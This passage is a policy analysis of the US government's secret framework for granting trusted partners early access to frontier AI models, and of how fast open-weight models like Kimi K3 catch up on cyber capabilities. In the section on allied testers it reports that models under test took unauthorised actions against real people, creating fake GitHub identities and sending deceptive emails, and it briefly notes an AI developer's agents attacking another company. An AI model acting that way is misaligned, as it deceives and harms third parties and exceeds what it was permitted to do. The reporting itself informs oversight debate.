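Companies that want early access are no better informed. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes partner status as perhaps one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America. Because there are no criteria to meet, lawyers can only offer general advice. One firm urged clients to approach the relevant agencies proactively, while Wilson Sonsini warned that partners might have to disclose sensitive information and agree to keep working with the government.

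The public may also see less of the government's testing. Officials told the Commerce Department's testing unit, CAISI, to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the order, according to unnamed sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

### The position in December

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including who had seen the text and whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress critique. By early December, there were still no reports that the framework had been published.

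Meanwhile, the White House had moved on to how developers supervise themselves. In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which relies on independent audits and internal controls (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A new White House task force adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for recommending how the government should handle AI, which ends in mid-February 2027. The task force commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*).

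On December 3 the White House published dates for the September promises (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by January 31, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting by then to review compliance. The promises remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

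These commitments could make developers more trustworthy, but they don't cover how officials choose a developer's first customers. An auditor could confirm that a company gave a model only to approved partners and still not know why the government approved them.

### Who counts as trusted

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that "trusted" can mean different things. It began in February 2026 during negotiations over using Claude on classified systems. The Pentagon responded to Anthropic's limits on military use by designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally uses for suppliers that an adversary might exploit to spy on or sabotage military systems. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work the day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress.

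The courts later split over the designation, which left the Pentagon with at least some power to exclude the company. In July, before either ruling, White House officials were planning to use Anthropic's Mythos in Gold Eagle, a project that the Pentagon supports. These positions can be compatible, because an agency can trust a model to find software flaws and still refuse to depend on a supplier that restricts how the military may use its products. But if the criteria for partners are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether officials rejected a company for poor security or for disagreeing with them.

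Trusting an organisation also doesn't guarantee that its models are under control, since in July 2026 a trusted developer's own agents attacked another company.

The status of allied governments is also unsettled. In August, Axios' sources did not know whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. In September, American officials reportedly asked laboratories to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until the US government had reviewed them. Britain was in the top group of the Diffusion Rule and is a founding member of Pax Silica, so few governments have a better claim to early access. The request is much milder than the 1946 law that cut Britain off from American atomic research, because it only delays access.

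The request has some justification. Every additional tester is another place from which a model could leak, and early tests might reveal weaknesses in American systems. But the British institute also finds problems that matter to Americans, and it will have less time to find them if it has to wait until shortly before the public launch. Nolan reports that in the institute's July tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. They created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key safeguards, so the count doesn't measure how they behave in normal use. Still, the tests show that an independent tester can find dangerous behaviour after American officials have already examined a company's models.

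### Power in a few hands

Critics mainly fear that a few officials and companies will use the list to favour each other. Just Security argues that the order suits both sides because the White House gains control over a technology that other companies need, while the leading developers get official approval and help design the rules their competitors will face. The order's instruction to design the framework "with AI developers" names no other group.

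The Center for American Progress describes two hypothetical abuses. Officials could approve the Republican National Committee for early access before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, or they could delay one company's model while releasing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. There is no evidence that either has happened. But such favouritism would be hard to detect because both the criteria and the choices are secret.

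The size of the advantage depends mostly on how long partners have a model to themselves. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks that models can complete grows by only about 9% in 13 days but about triples in six months. The companies that got GPT-5.6 early therefore gained little from their 13-day head start, though a new model can be a bigger step than the average trend suggests. If a restricted phase lasted half a year, a bank, drug company or software developer on the list could get ahead of competitors because of its early access rather than its own work.

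Smaller AI developers face a different disadvantage. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that the framework's secrecy favors established companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while most open-source developers never saw it. A company that knows roughly where the threshold lies can schedule its tests and tell investors when a model will be ready, while a company that doesn't may not find out until a month before launch.

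The White House disputes part of this account. An official told Axios that the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three, and Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also attended the August meetings. However, a source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Consulting a dozen large companies would be better than consulting three, but it would still leave out their smaller competitors and most of their customers.

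The large developers' position is also ambiguous. An OpenAI executive told Politico that the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations. Just Security treats this as an attempt to keep competitors out, but OpenAI may simply have wanted rules it could plan around after having to change a launch at the government's request. Predictable rules would also help smaller companies, if they could afford the tests.

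### Secrecy, speed and the lack of a statute

The government has good reasons to keep part of the process secret. If the NSA published its cyber benchmarks, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and foreign intelligence services would learn which kinds of attack worry the United States most. If the full list of partners were public, attackers might also learn where to look for a restricted model.

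None of this justifies withholding the rules for becoming a partner. If the rules required partners to run critical infrastructure, vet staff and keep logs, publishing them would give an attacker little help. Anthropic published the entry requirements for its security programme and named its first 11 outside partners. *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing* notes that most people inside AI companies have no security clearance, so even some of them may be unable to learn how the government judges their models.

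The need to act quickly is a better defence of what officials did in June. Anthropic had revealed Mythos Preview only in April, and Congress could not have written a licensing law in two months. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* blames legislators, who failed to act despite years of warnings and many proposed frameworks. It also quotes Ball's description of the result as "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Improvising was reasonable for a few weeks, but by December the framework had been finished for four months, long enough to publish at least a summary.

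The lack of a statute supports arguments both for and against the voluntary process. Just Security thinks the courts would have blocked a mandatory licensing system, because the order cites no law that could authorise one. A voluntary process was therefore the most the president could offer without Congress, and a developer may still refuse to join. But a licensing law would normally set criteria, deadlines and a way to challenge a decision, and developers now face pressure similar to a licence requirement without those protections. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that even the administration did not seem to know what a company had to do to get approval.

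### Published criteria and a right to appeal

Critics with different politics want the rules made public. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stronger AI regulation, says a rulebook that only technology companies can read doesn't work. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which generally favours free markets, calls the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The software industry mainly wants predictability. A representative of its trade group told Politico there was a "real need for a formal process", PYMNTS reported.

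The Center for American Progress would let the president restrict a model temporarily, but only with mandatory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the decision. These limits would apply whichever legal power the president used, including for an export-control letter or a request to delay a launch. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian-led federal framework. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that oversight belongs outside the national security agencies, where people can see and question it.

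A civilian agency would still need the NSA's help to test cyber capabilities. The agency could keep the benchmarks secret but publish the criteria for partners, the number approved in each sector and the longest time a model may stay restricted. A rejected applicant could get written reasons and ask a different official to review the decision. If the evidence were classified, the reviewer would need a security clearance, and the applicant might see only a summary.

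The White House could do most of this without Congress by publishing part of the framework and creating an internal appeal. Congress would probably have to pass a statute to give rejected applicants a reliable way to challenge decisions in court, because the order creates no enforceable rights.

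## Kimi K3: how fast open-weight models catch up

Restricting a frontier model to trusted partners protects little once anyone can download a model with the same capabilities. On July 16, 2026, a week after OpenAI's delayed public release of GPT-5.6, Moonshot launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service and promised to publish the weights by July 27. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it one of the largest open-weight models so far. Axios reported in *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) that K3 might rival the best American systems at a fraction of the cost.

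K3 tested the assumption that a lead lasts long enough to matter. It launched 100 days after Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners. If K3 could do what Mythos Preview did, defenders would get a head start of little more than 100 days.

### The joint British and American tests

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23, before the model's weights were public. They used two main tests.

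ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets credit for milestones ranging from crashing the program to running arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model.

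The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network with about 20 computers. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 had ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Best closed American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited to run any code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached on the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
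| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | not reported | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

K3 was therefore clearly better than an open-weight model released a month earlier, but far behind the best closed models. Its 32% came entirely from the earlier milestones, and an attacker gains little from crashing a browser without taking control of it. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the weak exploit results.

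One complete attack on the network in ten attempts is more worrying than it looks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, at least one of ten will succeed 65% of the time. But the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and real defenders might notice the failed attempts. The success rate is also uncertain, since one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%.

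The testers called their results preliminary. The way Moonshot hosted K3 limited which tests they could run, and K3's overall cyber score has a wide margin of error because it is based only on ExploitBench. The testers also switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the most those models could do, so, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out, they did not compare K3 with the models customers get. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. For a criminal choosing between K3 and the public version of a closed model, the gap was smaller than the table suggests.

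Open-weight developers soon closed much of the gap in writing exploits. According to a November report from two congressional committees (House Homeland Security Committee (2026)), an American AI developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, could build complete exploits at a level comparable to Mythos Preview, which had appeared five months earlier. Anthropic had forecast in June that comparable models would appear in 6 to 12 months, but Z.AI reached that level on this one skill in about three.

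American developers of closed models benefit if Washington fears open ones, so this claim needs support from other sources. The committees say that CAISI's parent agency ranked Z.AI's model as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October study in which Z.AI's GLM 5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the updates. Both findings make it more believable that the July results were out of date by autumn, though neither shows that Z.AI had matched Mythos Preview.

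### How researchers measure a lag

The simplest way to measure the lag is to compare the date an open-weight model reached a certain score with the date the first closed model reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index that combines several benchmarks on a scale that stays the same over time. By this measure, K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, or 84 days behind if counted from its hosted launch.

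By this method the lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so a lag figure can mislead unless it comes with a date. Moonshot published the weights of its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on November 4, when the model was 64 days behind. By December 3 no open-weight model had beaten it, so the lag had grown to 93 days. K3's own lag would have reached 194 days on November 3, the day before K3.1 Pro's weights came out, if no other open-weight model had overtaken it by then.

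Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index, on which the best open-weight models trailed by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) uses METR's time horizons and finds a lag of about 4.4 months.

The lag also depends on the skill. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about six months behind closed models overall but about four months behind in cybersecurity. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the cybersecurity lag also varied by task, from four months on 70 short tasks to nearly seven on long simulated attacks. AISI treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it is based on fewer tests.

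Public benchmarks probably make open-weight models look too good. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public benchmark by training it on very similar tasks. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis report that K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on their chosen set of benchmarks, but that they still prefer Fable 5 for everyday work.

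| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Combined index, best open-weight model on that day | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Combined index, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Time horizons | 4.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

Most of these estimates fall between three and eight months. The lag is closer to three months on public benchmarks just after a strong release, and closer to eight on unfamiliar tasks or in the weeks before the next release. K3's lag also varies by task. According to Mozilla, it led a ranking of website-building code and was half a point behind OpenAI's best model on a test of command-line work. On professional knowledge work, it was 92 Elo points behind Fable 5, which implies that graders would prefer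 Fable 5's answer about 63% of the time. Companies with commercial interests ran most of these tests.

Predictions that the lag will vanish deserve suspicion. In June, *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) drew a trend line through one popular index, and the line showed the lag reaching zero on that date. Dborin did not take the result very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. Cloutier and colleagues find that open-weight models have taken half as long to catch up in each successive "era" of AI, but there are only three eras, and the researchers chose the models and benchmarks that define them.

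### What three to eight months is worth

If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the best closed model can do tasks about 1.8 times as long as a model three months behind can, and about 4.7 times as long as a model eight months behind can. When the best closed model can do tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, a model three months behind can do tasks that take about 15 hours, and one eight months behind can do tasks that take just under 6.

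Mozilla gives a ratio of only 1.74 for its 4.4-month lag because it assumes that closed models' time horizons double every 5.5 months. If they double every 3.6 months, the same lag gives a ratio of 2.3. A follower that stays the same number of months behind therefore falls further behind in ability when progress speeds up.

This changes the meaning of AISI's finding that the cybersecurity lag shrank from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months in 2026. At the midpoints of those ranges, the 2025 lag of eight months is a factor of 2.2 at the older doubling time of seven months, and the 2026 lag of 5.5 months is a factor of 2.9 at the newer pace. By this measure, open-weight models were fewer months behind in 2026, but the gap in capability was wider. These factors are only indicative because METR and AISI use different tasks, but a shorter lag in months doesn't prove that the two groups of models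 are getting closer in ability.

The ratio matters to a government that wants to stay ahead of a rival. The number of months matters more to defenders, because the time a hospital needs to install a patch doesn't depend on how fast frontier AI improves.

### Matching a capability and having the compute to use it

A developer can match an American model on a benchmark and still have less power, because it may have too few chips to run many copies. US export controls have kept Chinese developers short of chips. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that a company in that position might publish its weights so that other companies can host the model on their own hardware. This spreads Moonshot's influence even if it can't serve every user itself, and Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access.

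The controls may therefore have encouraged the open releases that now undermine American restrictions on models. They limit how many customers Moonshot can serve from China, but American data centres can run the same weights without that limit. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most-used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, had open weights, and seven of those eight came from China.

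The United States still has more compute than China, so it can run more copies of a model for research, industry and the armed forces. That advantage offers little protection against criminals, who need much less compute. AISI estimated that one full attempt at its simulated network attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the closed models that performed similarly.

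K3 is harder to run privately. At the November rental price for a recent Nvidia chip, the 64 chips that Moonshot recommends would cost about $460 an hour. A lone hacker would probably use a hosting company, which could watch for misuse, but a criminal group could afford to rent the chips. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a developer publishes the weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Rented computing power may be one such chokepoint for the largest models, though it will become less useful as smaller models improve.

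Criminals don't need frontier models in any case. The House committees cite public reports that an attacker used a Chinese open-source tool and a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October.

### Washington debates open weights

David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House, used K3 to argue against regulation. In early June he had put the American lead at six to nine months and said that "every month counts" (Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*). The day after K3's launch, he called its results "concerning" and said America was "tying itself in knots" with measures such as bans on new data centres (Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026)).

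American restrictions can't explain much of K3's success. The government's most direct restriction on a launch, the limited release of GPT-5.6, lasted 13 days, about a seventh of K3's lag. Bans on data centres could matter more, but their effects would take years. Sacks has a better argument against restricting open-weight models themselves. In August, Webull reported, he said that such limits would not stop Chinese companies from "shipping the next Kimi" but would hurt American start-ups such as Harvey, which had built a cheap legal model on K3.

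Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) describes several plans officials considered in 2025 to limit Chinese AI. The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, which would effectively have cut off American access without a licence. The White House looked at letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach. Officials who opposed regulation blocked these plans, but some of those officials had left by the time K3 revived the idea of limits.

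Companies that sell closed models would gain from a ban. An unnamed source told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies brought the administration a new idea for banning open-source models every three to five months. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told Axios that he had not taken part in any conversation with the administration about banning Chinese open models. Nvidia has the opposite interest, because open-weight models increase demand for its chips from customers who don't own a frontier model.

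The administration settled on defending open weights in general while threatening particular Chinese companies over distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". After the White House left open models out of its testing framework in August, Chan said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that officials seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Washington had taken no Entity List action over distillation by mid-October. Washington relied instead on limits on government purchases, technical defences and support for American open-weight models.

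A ban on Chinese models in the United States would do almost nothing to preserve a lead, because only Americans would lose access to them. Z.AI was already on the Entity List when it released the model that reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits. The House committees raise a different concern. They compare Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace, and warn that models are harder to trace because users can adapt and rename them. This argument about dependence and hidden behaviour might justify keeping the models out of sensitive systems.

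Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) proposes making access to the American market depend on safety tests for all models, including Chinese open-weight ones. This would give Moonshot a commercial reason to make its models safer, but it would not affect someone who downloads the weights without seeking access to that market.

The committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative. Amazon published the weights of one, a model called Ergo, on December 1. By Raschka's measure, Ergo was 175 days behind the closed frontier, so the best American open-weight model trailed the best Chinese one by about three months.

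### Moonshot's own restriction

Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for K3.1 Pro, which it launched in October. This was one step that Western critics wanted.

Filtering has an advantage over training a model to refuse. The House committees say that anyone can strip the safeguards from Z.AI's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. An attacker who does this to a filtered model must still teach it the techniques it never learned. But attack material is widely available, and a capable group could train K3.1 Pro on it. The filter probably hinders unskilled criminals more than it does intelligence services.

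### Will China close its best models?

Beijing has its own reasons to restrict Chinese models. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting overseas access to the most advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). They also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Concern about American models such as Mythos had strengthened the case for protecting China's own.

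Nine days after that report, President Xi Jinping called for the world to "encourage open source and openness". But he also asked for "security and controllability", so Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against reading the speech as a final decision and thinks the government has not yet settled how to balance the two. Moonshot published K3's weights later that month and K3.1 Pro's in November, so Beijing had not stopped the strongest releases.

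Companies may stop releasing model weights without a government order. Alibaba offered Qwen3-Max only as a hosted service as early as September 2025. The House committees note that some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that has won customers with free weights has a reason to start charging them, although Moonshot's shortage of chips gives it a reason to keep publishing its weights.

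If China did close its best models, the American lead would not grow over the Chinese government, which would still have those models, but it would grow over criminals and smaller states. They would have to rely on older Chinese weights or on American ones, and by Raschka's December figures the best new open-weight model would then be about six months behind instead of three. American testers would find it harder to measure China's progress, and allies that had planned to fall back on Chinese weights if Washington cut them off would lose access to the newest ones. Woodward and Rogoyski say this fallback is more capable and more politically exposed than people commonly assume.

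### Relying on a short lead

There is a reasonable case for building policy on a lead of a few months. Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, which leaves open models in "perpetual catch-up". The leader then always has something that others lack, even though no single capability stays exclusive for long.

Public release dates may also understate the lead, because developers have their models before customers do. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic could have had Mythos for about 114 days before it released Fable 5. Adding that to Raschka's 93 days would give a lead of nearly seven months. That estimate is closer to an upper limit, since Chinese companies also take time to release a model after finishing it.

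A short lead is most useful for finite tasks, such as fixing a known set of flaws. AISI describes the lag as preparation time for defenders, and a difference of a few months considerably affects how much they can do. If repairs have a time constant of six months, defenders could repair 74% of systems during an eight-month lead, but only 57% in the five months that Z.AI reportedly needed to match Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits.

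The case is much weaker for a government that wants to use a lead to reshape relations with a rival. Current estimates all fall well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic hoped for, and a lead of three to eight months could shrink during a single round of negotiations. The leader also learns how close its followers are only when they publish, which is too late to prepare.

Overestimating how long open-weight models will take to catch up is also more dangerous than underestimating it. Defenders who plan for three months and get eight will have rushed some repairs and paid for extra staff. But if they plan for eight and get three, attackers will have the capability while many systems are still vulnerable, and nobody can recall the weights.
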